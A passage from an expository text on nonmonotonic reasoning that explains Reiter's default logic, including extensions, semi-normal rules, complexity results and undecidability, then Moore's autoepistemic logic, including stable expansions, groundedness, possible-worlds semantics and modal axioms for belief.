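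Sceptical reasoning still goes beyond the facts. In an example of Etherington's, the reasoner knows that A or B is a block, and a default rule lets him assume that any given object is not a block. In one extension only A is a block, and in the other only B is. He cannot tell which of them is a block, but he can conclude sceptically that exactly one is, although the facts allow both to be.

### The objection that neither rule should apply

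Reiter and Criscuolo thought both extensions were wrong. Their intuition was that someone who hears of a Republican Quaker should not assume anything about how warlike he is. If every extension is an acceptable set of beliefs, a theory that reflects this intuition should have a single extension, which leaves the question open.

Sceptical consequence leaves the question open, but it can still let in other conclusions that depend on the two rejected assumptions. Reiter and Criscuolo also give a version in which Republicans are typically hawks and no hawk is a pacifist, which allows a man to be neither. Suppose we add that hawks and pacifists both typically have strong views on military spending. The man is a pacifist in one extension and a hawk in the other, but he has strong views in both, so it is a sceptical consequence that he has them. Yet a man with ties to both camps may well have ended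 up somewhere in the middle, with no strong views. If neither assumption about him is reasonable, a conclusion that rests on one or the other seems unreasonable too.

To block both assumptions, Reiter and Criscuolo put the exceptions into the justifications:

Quaker(x) : M (¬Republican(x) ∧ Pacifist(x)) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : M (¬Quaker(x) ∧ ¬Pacifist(x)) / ¬Pacifist(x).

The Quaker rule's justification is inconsistent with the facts because Nixon is a Republican, and the Republican rule's justification is inconsistent with them because he is a Quaker. Neither rule applies, so the only extension is Th(W). A Quaker about whom nothing else is known is still a pacifist by default, since it is consistent to suppose that she is not a Republican.

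These rules are not normal, because their justifications include conditions that their consequents do not. Reiter and Criscuolo called rules of the form α : M(β ∧ γ) / γ semi-normal. They preferred to avoid such rules where they could, and offered a version that uses only normal rules, for cases where Quakers are typically not Republicans and Republicans are typically not Quakers. In this version, the reasoner first assumes that a given Quaker is not a Republican, and then applies a rule whose prerequisite is "Quaker and not Republican". He cannot make that assumption about Nixon, so he never applies the rule. The drawback is that he now forms an opinion about the party membership of every Quaker he hears of.

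Either way, the person who writes the rules has to anticipate the conflict. Semi-normal rules bring back a list of exceptions, although the reasoner does not have to disprove each one, as it would in classical logic. Reiter and Criscuolo acknowledged that a default rule that is reasonable alone can produce unwarranted conclusions when it joins others, whereas in classical logic, adding a true sentence to a true description of the world leaves the description true. They proposed a program that would search a database for pairs of rules with opposite consequents and ask the user what to assume about individuals to whom both apply.

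A program would need to ask because the form of the rules does not determine the answer. Reiter and Criscuolo also consider "Typically full-time students are not employed" and "Typically adults are employed". These have the same form as the rules about Quakers and Republicans, but they thought people would assume that an adult full-time student is not employed. People also prefer a default about penguins to one about birds, but plain default logic treats that pair as a tie too.

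### What normal rules guarantee

In 1980 Reiter claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal, meaning that they have the form α : Mγ / γ. Later that year he and Criscuolo withdrew the claim, saying that it appeared to hold only if one ignored interactions between rules. They were understandably reluctant to give up normal rules, because theories that contain only normal rules have three properties that default theories in general lack.

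**An extension always exists.** If W is inconsistent, the set of all sentences is an extension. Otherwise, we list the rules in some order and start from Th(W). At each step, we find the earliest rule whose prerequisite the reasoner believes and whose consequent he neither believes nor disbelieves, add its consequent, and take the deductive closure. The union E of all the sets obtained in this way is an extension.

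Each addition is consistent with what came before, so E is consistent. If the reasoner has applied a rule with consequent γ, then γ is in E and ¬γ is not. Since γ is also the rule's justification, every rule he applied survives when he tests it against E, and so everything in E is in Γ(E). Conversely, suppose that a rule's prerequisite is in E and its justification is consistent with E. The prerequisite entered E at some step. Only finitely many rules come earlier in the list, and the reasoner applies each at most once, so he eventually applies this rule unless its consequent is already in E. E is therefore closed under the surviving rules. Γ(E) is the smallest such set, so it contains nothing outside E. Hence E = Γ(E).

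At each step, this construction uses only the beliefs the reasoner already has, which the general construction in stages could not do. Etherington attributes this to the same feature of normal rules. Applying a normal rule adds its justification to the reasoner's beliefs, so any normal rule that could refute that justification no longer applies.

**Adding normal rules never destroys an extension.** If E is an extension of (D, W) and D′ is a further set of normal rules, then (D ∪ D′, W) has an extension that contains all of E. Reiter called this property semi-monotonicity. The same construction produces the new extension when it starts from E and uses the enlarged set of rules. Later steps cannot undo the applications that produced E, for the reason just given.

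Semi-monotonicity covers new default rules but not new facts. Adding Penguin(Tweety) to W, for example, destroyed an extension of a normal theory. Even a new default rule can remove a sceptical conclusion. With only the Quaker rule, the theory has one extension, in which Nixon is a pacifist. Adding the Republican rule preserves that extension but creates a second in which he is not a pacifist, so "Nixon is a pacifist" is no longer a sceptical consequence.

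**Distinct extensions of a normal theory contradict each other.** Suppose that E and F are extensions of a normal theory and that E ∪ F is consistent. E is built in stages from W, and F contains all of W. Suppose F also contains everything in E up to some stage, and that a rule applied at the next stage adds γ. The rule's prerequisite is then in F. Since γ is in E and E ∪ F is consistent, ¬γ is not in F. So the rule also applies in F, and γ is in F. By induction, all of E is in F. By the same argument, all of F is in E, so E = F.

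A reasoner who chooses between two extensions of a normal theory is therefore choosing between contradictory answers to some question, as in the Nixon example. In other theories, the extensions may be consistent with each other. For example, Reiter's troublesome pair from 1978 becomes the rules : M¬A / B and : M¬B / A, neither of which is normal. The extensions are Th({A}) and Th({B}), and A and B can both be true.

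Semi-normal theories can lack all the guarantees, as Reiter and Criscuolo (1981), in *On Interacting Defaults*, reported of existence and semi-monotonicity in the published version of their paper. Etherington gives a theory with no extension that consists of three semi-normal rules:

: M(A ∧ ¬B) / A

: M(B ∧ ¬C) / B

: M(C ∧ ¬A) / C.

If the reasoner applies only one of these rules, another remains applicable, and if he applies any two, the consequent of one refutes the justification of the other. Etherington could not find a natural situation that fits this pattern, but a quarrel might fit it. Ann goes to parties unless Bob is going, Bob goes unless Carol is going, and Carol goes unless Ann is going. Each rule seems sensible, but together they give a host no acceptable set of beliefs about who will come. In real life the three would somehow settle who goes, so the rules describe them badly.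 Etherington showed that extensions exist for a large class of semi-normal theories, which he called ordered, that have no circular dependencies of this sort.

The loss of semi-monotonicity is easier to live with, and sometimes it is what one wants. Antoniou mentions a rule of German football organisers that a match takes place unless there is snow in the stadium. In semi-normal form this is

Football : M(¬Snow ∧ TakesPlace) / TakesPlace.

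If a match is due and nothing else is known, the only extension contains TakesPlace. If the organisers then add a default rule for January, : M Snow / Snow, the old extension disappears, and the only extension of the new theory contains Snow and does not contain TakesPlace. This is the right result, because organisers who expect snow should stop assuming that the match will go ahead.

Other logicians have changed the definition of an extension to recover the guarantees. Brewka and colleagues describe a version by Witold Łukaszewicz in which the reasoner also records the justifications he has relied on, and may apply a rule only if its consequent does not contradict any of them. In that system extensions always exist and semi-monotonicity holds for all rules. The rule : Mp / ¬p never applies, since its consequent contradicts its own justification. But the organisers can then also keep their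 original belief, because once they have assumed that there will be no snow, they can refuse to apply the rule for January.

### How hard it is to compute

Reiter hoped in 1978 that defaults would often make reasoning require less computation, as with the airline schedule. In the worst case, however, reasoning with default rules is harder than classical reasoning.

The exact results concern propositional logic, which has no quantifiers and builds its sentences from simple ones with "and", "or" and "not". Even there, deciding whether a set of sentences is consistent is hard. The problem is in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a list of which simple sentences are true. Deciding consistency is among the hardest problems in NP, and nobody knows a method that solves all cases in polynomial time,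 meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In 1992 Georg Gottlob showed that default logic is one level higher, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes. A certificate that a sentence is a credulous consequence can list the default rules that generate an extension containing it. But checking the certificate involves testing which justifications are consistent, which is already as hard as any problem in NP. Problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of this kind form the class Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether a theory has an extension and whether a sentence is a credulous consequence are both complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in it. Sceptical consequence is complete for the complementary class Π₂ᵖ, where "no" answers have such certificates, in this case an extension that lacks the sentence.

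Stillman (1992) showed in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* that credulous and sceptical consequence remain just as hard to decide when every rule is normal. A normal theory always has an extension, but deciding whether a semi-normal theory has one is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Brewka and colleagues distinguish two independent sources of difficulty: the classical logic inside the default theory and the search for the right combination of default rules. Even if any question of classical consequence could be settled in a single step, the search would still be as hard as the hardest problems in NP or co-NP. Making the reasoning tractable therefore requires restricting how the rules interact, as well as keeping the sentences simple. However, a default theory can express some bodies of knowledge in exponentially less space than classical logic needs.

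Propositional default reasoning is decidable, because a program that tries every combination of rules will eventually give the right answer. Adding quantifiers makes it undecidable. Classical first-order logic is only semi-decidable, which means that a program can list all possible proofs one after another and will find a proof of A if there is one, but may run forever if A does not follow. There is therefore no general method for confirming that a sentence does *not* follow, which a reasoner must do before applying a default rule.

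A short argument shows that the obstacle is unavoidable. Let B be any first-order sentence, let q be a simple sentence that does not occur in B, and consider the theory with no facts and the single normal rule

: M(B ∧ q) / B ∧ q.

If B is consistent, the only extension contains q. If B is inconsistent, the only extension contains just the logical truths, which do not include q. So q is a consequence of the theory exactly when B is consistent. Suppose a program could confirm every true claim that a given sentence is a consequence of a given default theory. It could then confirm the consistency of every consistent sentence. A second program could list proofs and so eventually find every inconsistent sentence. Together, the two programs would decide whether any given sentence is consistent, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Default consequence is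 therefore not even semi-decidable. This applies to both credulous and sceptical consequence, because the theory in the argument has only one extension.

Reiter had expected something like this, remarking in 1978 that it might be impossible for any program to list all the theorems of a default theory, unlike those of "what normally passes for a logic".

People who assume that a bird flies do not carry out an endless consistency test, and Reiter and Criscuolo suggested a shortcut that a program might use to avoid one. The program starts from "Tweety is a bird" and derives what follows from the hard facts alone. In a hierarchy of classes, this means moving up from birds to the wider classes that contain them, so the search does not reach the exceptions, which lie below or to one side. If the program has not derived "Tweety does not fly" within some fixed number of steps, it is "a good bet"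 that the default is safe. This works better than assuming that Tweety flies and looking for a contradiction, because that assumption immediately implies that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not dead and so on, and the program has to go through all the exceptions.

A reasoner who concludes that Tweety flies after a limited search for a proof that he does not can be wrong if that proof is longer than the limit allows, or if another default rule supplies the opposite conclusion. A reasoner who later finds the longer proof is correcting a mistake, because the belief that Tweety flies was never in any extension of his theory.

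## Moore's autoepistemic logic

Reiter's default rules let a reasoner conclude that Tweety flies, but nothing in default logic shows that someone who accepts the premises ought to accept the conclusion. Moore thought this could be shown for one kind of everyday reasoning, because that reasoning is valid in the ordinary sense. He used two examples about himself to distinguish it from another kind.

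In the first example, Moore supposed that most MIT graduates are eldest sons and concluded that, as an MIT graduate, he was probably one too. He called this default reasoning. In the second, he believed that he had no older brother because he would know about one if he had one, and he knew of none. He called this autoepistemic reasoning. He had not learned that he had no older brother from a parent or pieced it together from other evidence. He criticized McDermott and Doyle for explaining their logic with examples of default reasoning, although it was much better suited to the autoepistemic kind.

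### Is the inference about the brother valid?

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The inference about MIT graduates is not valid, because even if most MIT graduates are eldest sons and Moore is an MIT graduate, he could still be the youngest of five. The premises give him a good reason to believe the conclusion but don't guarantee it, so he has to hold it tentatively.

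The inference about the brother has two premises: "If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one" and "I do not believe that I have one". In classical logic, they entail that he has no older brother. If he does have one, one of the premises was false. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* defends Moore on this point, arguing that an inference of this type can lead to a false conclusion only from a false premise.

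The reasoning is still nonmonotonic, because a man who learns that he has an older brother withdraws the conclusion. Moore credited the explanation to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had commented on McDermott's work at a conference in 1980. Indexical words, such as "I", "here" and "now", refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. "I am hungry" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, and nobody finds this logically puzzling. "I do not believe that I have an older brother" is also indexical, because it refers to what the speaker believes at the time. Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, later identified an indexical element in default logic as well.

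This means rejecting one of the four incompatible claims about Tweety, the claim that learning something new adds a premise and removes none. When the man hears about his brother, he gains the premise "I have an older brother" and loses the premise "I do not believe that I have one". His conclusions can therefore be classical consequences of his premises before and after he hears the news.

However, it is easy to make an inference valid if one can choose its premises. The MIT graduate could reason that he would believe he was not an eldest son if he were not one, that he has no such belief, and that he is therefore an eldest son. This inference and the one about the brother are both valid, and the only risk in each is that the conditional premise is false. People accept "If I had an older brother, I would know" because families usually talk about their members, which is a generalisation with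 exceptions. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, list the older brother example as one of several kinds of default. Moore allowed for mixed cases, such as believing that one knows about *most* of the birds that cannot fly. He considered inferences from such a belief defeasible, but only because they are also default inferences.

So Moore's distinction is between two beliefs about birds, one of which can be true while the other is false, rather than between safe and risky reasoning. Suppose the keeper of the aviary with 95 flying birds knows about the four penguins but has not noticed the injured sparrow. "Most birds here fly" is true, but "Every bird here flies unless I believe that it doesn't" is false because of the sparrow. In a penguin house with 95 penguins and five finches, the first statement is false, but the second is true for a keeper who can recognise a penguin, because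 every bird that he does not believe to be flightless flies.

### The language and its interpretation

Autoepistemic logic adds one operator, L, to propositional logic. LP means "I believe P", where "I" is the reasoner whose beliefs are being described, and MP is short for ¬L¬P. L can be nested, so L¬LP means "I believe that I do not believe P". Moore left out quantifiers because combining them with L raises separate problems. He called formulas without L "objective".

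The premise about the brother becomes

Brother → L Brother.

An autoepistemic theory T is the set of all the formulas that some reasoner believes. Interpreting T requires a truth value for each simple sentence and each formula of the form LP. The outside world determines whether the simple sentences are true, while LP is true exactly when P is in T. Moore called an assignment of truth values that follows this rule for LP an autoepistemic interpretation of T. If it also makes every formula in T true, it is an autoepistemic model of T. For example, when a man wrongly believes that he has an older brother, Brother is false and L Brother is true. The interpretation that corresponds to the actual world is then not a model of his theory, because one of his beliefs is false.

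Given a set of premises A, Moore wanted an ideal reasoner's theory T to meet two requirements:

- **Soundness.** Every autoepistemic interpretation of T that makes A true also makes all of T true. If the premises are true, then so are all of the reasoner's beliefs.
- **Semantic completeness.** T contains every formula that is true in all the autoepistemic models of T. The reasoner believes everything that must be true if his beliefs are true and are the beliefs he has.

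No person meets the second requirement, because T is infinite. Moore described the theory as a competence model, which assumes unlimited time and memory. He thought rational agents ought to come closer to it as they gain more of both.

### Stability

Both requirements refer to all possible interpretations, which makes them awkward to check. Moore found equivalent conditions on the contents of T itself. For completeness he used three conditions that Stalnaker had proposed in a note that circulated in 1980 and reached print only in 1993:

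1. If P₁, …, Pₙ are in T and Q follows from them by propositional logic, then Q is in T.
2. Whenever T contains P, it also contains LP.
3. Whenever T lacks P, it contains ¬LP.

Propositional logic treats LP as a simple sentence, so condition 1 alone implies nothing about belief. Stalnaker called a state of belief that meets all three conditions stable, because an ideally rational agent in that state could draw no further conclusions. Such an agent may have no opinion about whether it is raining, but he always has an opinion about whether he believes it is raining, and if his beliefs are consistent, that opinion is correct.

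The conditions explain an old philosophical puzzle. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, ask why it is extremely odd to say "P is true, but I don't believe P" but not at all odd to say "P is true, but he doesn't believe P". The sentence P ∧ ¬LP can be true, since everyone is ignorant of something. But a reasoner who believes it believes both P and ¬LP, by condition 1. Because he believes P, he also believes LP, by condition 2, so his beliefs are inconsistent.

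Every stable theory T also contains LP → P for every formula P, which is a less welcome result. If P is in T, then LP → P follows from it. If P is not in T, then ¬LP is in T, and LP → P follows from that. The ideal reasoner therefore believes of each of his beliefs that it is not mistaken. In the same volume David Israel objects to this principle, citing the paradox of the preface, in which an author stands by every statement in a book and still expects the book to contain errors. Moore's reasoner cannot expect errors among his own beliefs without contradicting himself, because if he believes each of a thousand statements, he must also believe, by condition 1, that all thousand are true.

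Moore also proved that two stable theories with the same objective formulas are identical. The objective formulas determine, through conditions 2 and 3, which formulas with a single layer of L the reasoner believes. Those determine the formulas with two layers, and so on. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) calls the set of objective formulas the kernel of the theory. The kernel is enough to describe an infinite stable theory.

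Moore proved that T is semantically complete if and only if it is stable. Completeness implies stability almost immediately, because a complete T contains every formula that is true in all its autoepistemic models. These formulas include all logical consequences of T's members, LP for each P in T, and ¬LP for each P not in T.

For the other direction, suppose that T is stable and does not contain P. Since T is closed under propositional logic, P does not follow from T, so some assignment of truth values makes all of T true and P false. Because T is stable, it contains LQ for every Q in T and ¬LQ for every other Q, so this assignment makes LQ true exactly when Q is in T. The assignment is therefore an autoepistemic model of T in which P is false. Thus T contains every formula that is true in all its autoepistemic models, which means that it is complete.

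### Groundedness and stable expansions

Stability puts no limit on what a reasoner believes without evidence. With no premises at all, he could believe that the moon is made of cheese, together with all the consequences of this and all the right beliefs about his own beliefs, and his theory would be stable. Moore therefore added a second condition. T is grounded in A if every formula in T follows by propositional logic from

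A ∪ {LP : P ∈ T} ∪ {¬LP : P ∉ T}.

The reasoner may use his premises and the facts about what he does and does not believe, but nothing else.

Moore proved that T is sound with respect to A if and only if T is grounded in A. T is grounded in A when it follows from the displayed set, which means that every assignment of truth values that makes all the formulas in the set true also makes T true. These assignments are exactly the autoepistemic interpretations of T that make A true, and T is sound with respect to A when all of them make T true.

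An ideal reasoner's beliefs should therefore include A, be stable and be grounded in A. Moore called a theory that meets all three conditions a stable expansion of A. They can be combined into one equation:

T = Th(A ∪ {LP : P ∈ T} ∪ {¬LP : P ∉ T}).

Like Reiter's definition of an extension, this is a fixed-point equation, with T on both sides. But Moore derived it from an account of what the formulas mean and what an ideal reasoner should believe, while Reiter had no comparable account of his rules.

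The brother example has a single expansion. If Brother is not in T, the right-hand side contains ¬L Brother, which together with Brother → L Brother implies ¬Brother, so the reasoner correctly concludes that he has no older brother. If Brother is in T, the right-hand side contains L Brother, but Brother does not follow from L Brother and the premise, so T is not grounded.

For Tweety, the premises are Bird and (Bird ∧ ¬L¬Flies) → Flies. The only expansion contains Flies, because the reasoner does not believe ¬Flies and can reflect on that fact. If he adds Penguin and Penguin → ¬Flies to his premises, he does believe ¬Flies, so the conditional no longer applies. Default logic gives the same results.

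Adding Brother to the premises of the first example exposes a difficulty in Moore's account of defeasibility. He argued that purely autoepistemic reasoning is not defeasible because someone who believes that he already knows every flightless bird cannot consistently keep that belief while accepting a new one. In his logic, however, the premises Brother → L Brother and Brother have a consistent expansion, which contains both of them. The conditional survives the discovery because L now refers to the enlarged set of beliefs, and relative to those beliefs it is true. The discovery refuted the belief that he would already have known, but L cannot express that belief because it does not refer to times. A man who first hears of an older brother at the age of forty has some reason to doubt that he would know if he had an older sister, but Moore's reasoner would trust a premise to that effect as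 much as before.

### Three small sets of premises

The lecture slides *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002) give a procedure for finding expansions by hand. For each formula P that comes directly after an L in the premises, one guesses whether the reasoner believes P and adds LP or ¬LP to the premises accordingly. One then works out what follows and checks whether the result agrees with the guesses. With n such formulas, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of guesses.

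The premises {¬LP → Q, ¬LQ → P} mean that if the reasoner does not believe P, then Q is true, and if he does not believe Q, then P is true. There are four possible guesses about which of P and Q he believes.

| Beliefs guessed | What follows about P and Q | Expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| neither P nor Q | both P and Q | no |
| P only | P | yes |
| Q only | Q | yes |
| both P and Q | neither | no |

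The premises correspond to the pair of rules that troubled Reiter in 1978, and they have two expansions, one with P and one with Q. Moore argued that what follows from the premises depends on who is asking. The reasoner may hold either set of beliefs. An outside observer who knows only the premises, and that the reasoner is ideally rational, can attribute to him just the beliefs that the two sets share, such as P ∨ Q. These shared beliefs are the sceptical consequences of the premises.

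The theory {¬LP → P} has no expansion. If the reasoner does not believe P, then ¬LP is true and P follows, so he would have to believe P. If he does believe P, then ¬LP is false and the premise is true whether or not P is, so it gives him no support for P.

The corresponding default theory, with the rule : M¬P / P, also has no extension, but there one could blame the person who wrote the rule. It is harder to blame anyone for the autoepistemic premise, because it may simply be true. Suppose a man's friends, who never break their word, tell him there will be a party on his birthday unless he expects one. If he does not expect a party, there will be one, and he can work this out. If he does expect a party, the promise no longer gives him any reason to. He knows the promise is true, but he cannot base a stable set of beliefs on it. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*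 compares this premise to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false".

Other sets of premises have no expansion because they imply that the reasoner holds a belief for which he has no grounds. Moore gives the example {P, P → LQ}, which implies that the reasoner believes Q. If Q is not in T, then T contains ¬LQ, which contradicts the premises. If Q is in T, nothing supports it, since believing Q is not evidence for Q. McDermott and Doyle had regarded the lack of a consistent belief set in this case as a defect of their own logic, but Moore thought this result was correct.

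The premise set {LP → P} has two expansions. If we guess that the reasoner does not believe P, the premise is true and P does not follow, which agrees with the guess. If we guess that he does believe P, then LP is true and P follows from LP and the premise, which also agrees, although he then believes P only because he believes P.

### The same logic with possible worlds

In his first paper, Moore could give only an informal argument that the premises {¬LP → Q, ¬LQ → P} have two expansions. The definition requires a truth value for each of infinitely many formulas of the form LP, and he had no compact way to write these down. The following year he replaced these truth values with a set of possible worlds.

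Let B be the set of worlds that the reasoner considers possible. LP is true at B when P is true at every world in B. Moore proved that the stable theories are exactly the sets of formulas that are true throughout some such B; Halpern and Moses, and separately Melvin Fitting, found the same result independently. These sets are stable because the formulas true at every world in B are closed under logic, and if P is true at all of these worlds then so is LP, while if P is false at one of them then ¬LP is true at all of them. Conversely, take any stable theory and let B be the set of worlds where its kernel is true. The formulas true throughout B form a stable theory with the same kernel, and stable theories with the same kernel are identical.

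The actual world may lie outside B, in which case the reasoner is mistaken about something. To evaluate a premise at a world w, one therefore needs both w and B. The world w determines whether the simple sentences are true, and B determines whether formulas that begin with L are true. B is an expansion of the premises A when

B = {w : all of A is true at w, with L evaluated at B}.

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (1998), in *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*, state the condition in this form. Its nonempty solutions correspond exactly to the consistent stable expansions.

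The equation sets two conditions. The first is that every world in B must satisfy the premises, which means that the reasoner believes them. The second, groundedness, is that every world that satisfies the premises must be in B, so the reasoner may not rule out a possibility that his premises and the facts about his beliefs leave open. Hector Levesque later described the idea behind groundedness as the assumption that the premises are *all* the reasoner knows.

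With a single sentence P there are only two worlds, one where P is true and one where it is false, and four possible choices of B.

| Worlds in B | LP | Worlds that satisfy ¬LP → P | Worlds that satisfy LP → P |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | false | P true | both |
| P true | true | both | P true |
| P false | false | P true | both |
| none | true | both | P true |

B is an expansion if the entry for the premise matches the one in the first column. For ¬LP → P, no row matches. A reasoner who starts by considering both worlds possible moves to the world where P is true, then back to both, and keeps alternating, like the man wondering about his party. For LP → P, the top two rows match.

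Two sentences, P and Q, give four worlds and sixteen choices of B. For {¬LP → Q, ¬LQ → P}, one solution contains the two worlds where P is true, and the other contains the two where Q is true. Moore could also show why believing both P and Q is wrong. If B contains only the world where both are true, then LP and LQ are true, and the premises hold at all four worlds. The premises therefore give the reasoner no reason to rule out the other three worlds, and if P and Q are in fact both false, his beliefs are false even though his premises are true.

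With finitely many simple sentences there are finitely many sets of worlds, so checking each set will find all the expansions. This quickly becomes impractical, because n simple sentences give 2ⁿ worlds and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of worlds. Denecker and colleagues note that deciding whether a set of premises has an expansion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a default theory has an extension.

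### Beliefs that support themselves

The second expansion of {LP → P}, in which the reasoner believes P, meets all of Moore's conditions. It is sound because if the reasoner believes P and the premise is true, P must be true. Soundness applies to a finished set of beliefs, regardless of how the reasoner could have arrived at it. As Moore put it, it is as if one can acquire the belief first and justify it later.

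Whether this is acceptable depends on why the premise is true. Suppose a nervous speaker knows her talk will go well if she believes it will, because confidence improves her delivery. If she believes it, her belief will be true, and if she does not, she has overlooked nothing. Two permissible states of belief therefore describe her situation rather well. Now suppose a man trusts his memory and accepts the premise "If I believe that I locked the door, then I locked it", but remembers nothing about the door this morning. The logic allows him to be certain that he locked it, on the grounds that he is certain. No one would call that ideally rational, but his premise has the same form as the speaker's, so the logic cannot treat the two differently.

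*Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* rejects the second expansion if LP means that P is derivable from the reasoner's premises. "If P is derivable, then P" is useless as a means of deriving P, so P is not derivable and the reasoner should not believe it. The paper leaves open whether self-supporting beliefs might be acceptable on other readings of L. It also gives an example in which an unsupported belief arises from a plausible attempt to compute an expansion. The premises are

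{P, ¬LP → Q, LQ → Q}.

Since P is a premise, the reasoner believes it, so ¬LP is false and he has no independent reason to believe Q. But suppose he starts with no opinions and works out his beliefs in rounds. In the first round he does not yet believe P, so he concludes Q along with P. In the second round he believes P, so he loses his only evidence for Q. He keeps Q anyway, because he now believes it and the premise LQ → Q lets him infer it from that belief. The process stops at an expansion that contains Q, although there is another that does not.

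Beliefs can also support one another in a circle. The lecture slides give the premises {LP → Q, LQ → P}, which have one expansion in which the reasoner believes neither P nor Q and another in which he believes both. The objective beliefs in one expansion can therefore be a proper subset of those in another, whereas no extension of a default theory is a proper subset of another. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) describes this lack of minimality as an important difference from default logic.

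According to *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021), self-supporting beliefs motivated most later alternative versions of autoepistemic logic. Several of these versions keep the operator L and tighten groundedness. Under what the slides call moderate groundedness, the reasoner may assume only his premises and ¬LP for each objective P that he does not believe. He may no longer assume LP for each P that he believes, and must derive it, like everything else, with a stronger logic that includes general laws about belief. This eliminates both the self-supporting expansion of {LP → P} and the circular one.

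Moderate groundedness still permits some odd reasoning. The premises {¬LP → Q, LP → P} have two expansions, one with P and one with Q, and both are moderately grounded. In the expansion with P, the reasoner can argue that he must believe P, because he does not believe Q and would have concluded Q if he did not believe P. From this and LP → P he derives P. He therefore concludes that he believes P before he has any reason to think P is true. A stricter condition, strong groundedness, excludes this expansion and leaves only the one with Q.

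## Belief as necessity, consistency as possibility

The operators L and M are the box and the diamond of modal logic, applied to the set B of worlds that a reasoner's beliefs allow. In Moore's possible-world semantics, LP is true when P is true at every world in B. MP is short for ¬L¬P, so it is true when P is true at one or more worlds in B. Moore took L as basic because he was studying belief, while McDermott and Doyle took M as basic because they were studying consistency. The two operators are related in the same way whichever one is taken as basic.

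LP means that P is true at every world a person's beliefs allow, and MP means that P is true at some world they allow, whether or not P is necessary or possible in fact. Suppose a woman believes that her car is in the garage, but a thief drove it away an hour ago. L Garage is true of her because the car is in the garage at every world her beliefs allow, even though it is gone and never had to be there. Similarly, if a man knows only that Tweety is a bird, M Flies is true of him because Tweety flies at some of the worlds his beliefs allow, even if Tweety is a penguin and could not possibly fly.

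Reiter's M has the same meaning inside a default rule. If B is the set of worlds where every sentence of an extension E is true, then a justification β is consistent with E exactly when β is true at at least one world in B. The prerequisite α plays the role of Lα. However, because Reiter's M occurs only inside rules, a reasoner cannot nest one M inside another or derive a formula that begins with M. Reiter and Criscuolo treat defaults as rules of inference, so the defaults are not among the reasoner's beliefs.

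In McDermott and Doyle's logic and in Moore's, M belongs to the language, so (Bird ∧ M Flies) → Flies is an ordinary sentence. Moore thought this made McDermott and Doyle's approach more interesting than some others, because a reasoner can infer a default. For example, a visitor to a remote island might believe that either her guidebook is out of date or any bird there is flightless unless she believes otherwise. If she learns that the guidebook is up to date, she can derive the default about the island's birds. Reiter's logic can produce the same conclusions about particular birds if a rule's prerequisite includes "the guidebook is up to date", but the person who writes the rules has to think of including it.

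### Which axioms hold for belief

Logicians classify modal logics by their axioms for the box. The table lists four common axioms, with L as the box, and shows which are true of every ideal believer in Moore's sense.

| Axiom | Meaning for belief | True of every ideal believer? |
|---|---|---|
| K: L(P → Q) → (LP → LQ) | If he believes "if P then Q" and believes P, he believes Q. | yes |
| 4: LP → LLP | If he believes P, he believes that he believes it. | yes |
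| 5: ¬LP → L¬LP | If he does not believe P, he believes that he does not. | yes |
| T: LP → P | If he believes P, then P is true. | no |

K, 4 and 5 express Stalnaker's three conditions for a stable theory. An ideal believer accepts every instance of T, but T can fail when the actual world lies outside B, as it does for the woman with the stolen car.

The logic T combines the axioms K and T. Adding axiom 4 gives the logic S4, and adding axiom 5 to S4 gives S5. The logic of an ideal believer is S5 without axiom T, which Stalnaker called weak S5 and others call K45.

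Axiom T would be right if L meant "I know", since nobody can know something false. But Moore pointed out that an agent reflecting on his knowledge could not reason nonmonotonically in the same way. If he wrongly believes P, he will think he knows P, so he cannot always tell by reflection what he does not know. The inference about the older brother starts instead from what the agent does not believe, which he can tell by reflection.

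K, 4 and 5 are true of ideal believers, but real people do not always notice what follows from their beliefs, or which beliefs they lack. In a paper in Moore and colleagues, Israel proposed replacing the assumptions about introspection with a weaker axiom, LP → ¬L¬LP. It requires only that someone who believes P does not also believe that he does not believe it. An ideal believer with consistent beliefs also satisfies this axiom, because if he believes P, then by axiom 4 he believes LP and so cannot also believe ¬LP. Israel's axiom is more plausible for people, but it would not be enough for Moore's purposes. Without axiom 5, a man who does not believe he has an older brother might never notice that he lacks this belief, and so could not use its absence to conclude that he has no older brother.

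### Believing that P is false and that P is possible

McDermott and Doyle, in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, intended their systems to model reasoners who make predictions from incomplete information and later revise them. In the propositional version of their first logic, a set of beliefs E based on premises A has to satisfy

E = Th(A ∪ {¬LP : P ∉ E}).

In McDermott and Doyle's first logic, the reasoner may add ¬LP for every P he does not believe or, in their notation, MP whenever he does not believe ¬P. Moore's equation for a stable expansion also adds LP for every P the reasoner believes. Moore traced essentially all the peculiarities of the first logic to its omission of these LP formulas.

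One peculiarity of McDermott and Doyle's logic is that a reasoner can consistently believe both MP ("it is consistent that Tweety flies") and ¬P ("Tweety does not fly"). MP is short for ¬L¬P, which contradicts L¬P, but the reasoner cannot infer L¬P from ¬P. Moore's reasoner believes L¬P whenever he believes ¬P, so also believing MP would make his beliefs inconsistent. The possible-worlds definition rules out the combination too, because if ¬P is true at every world in B, then P is true at none of them and MP is false. Moore commented that McDermott and Doyle's agents know everything about what they do not believe but may know nothing about what they do believe.

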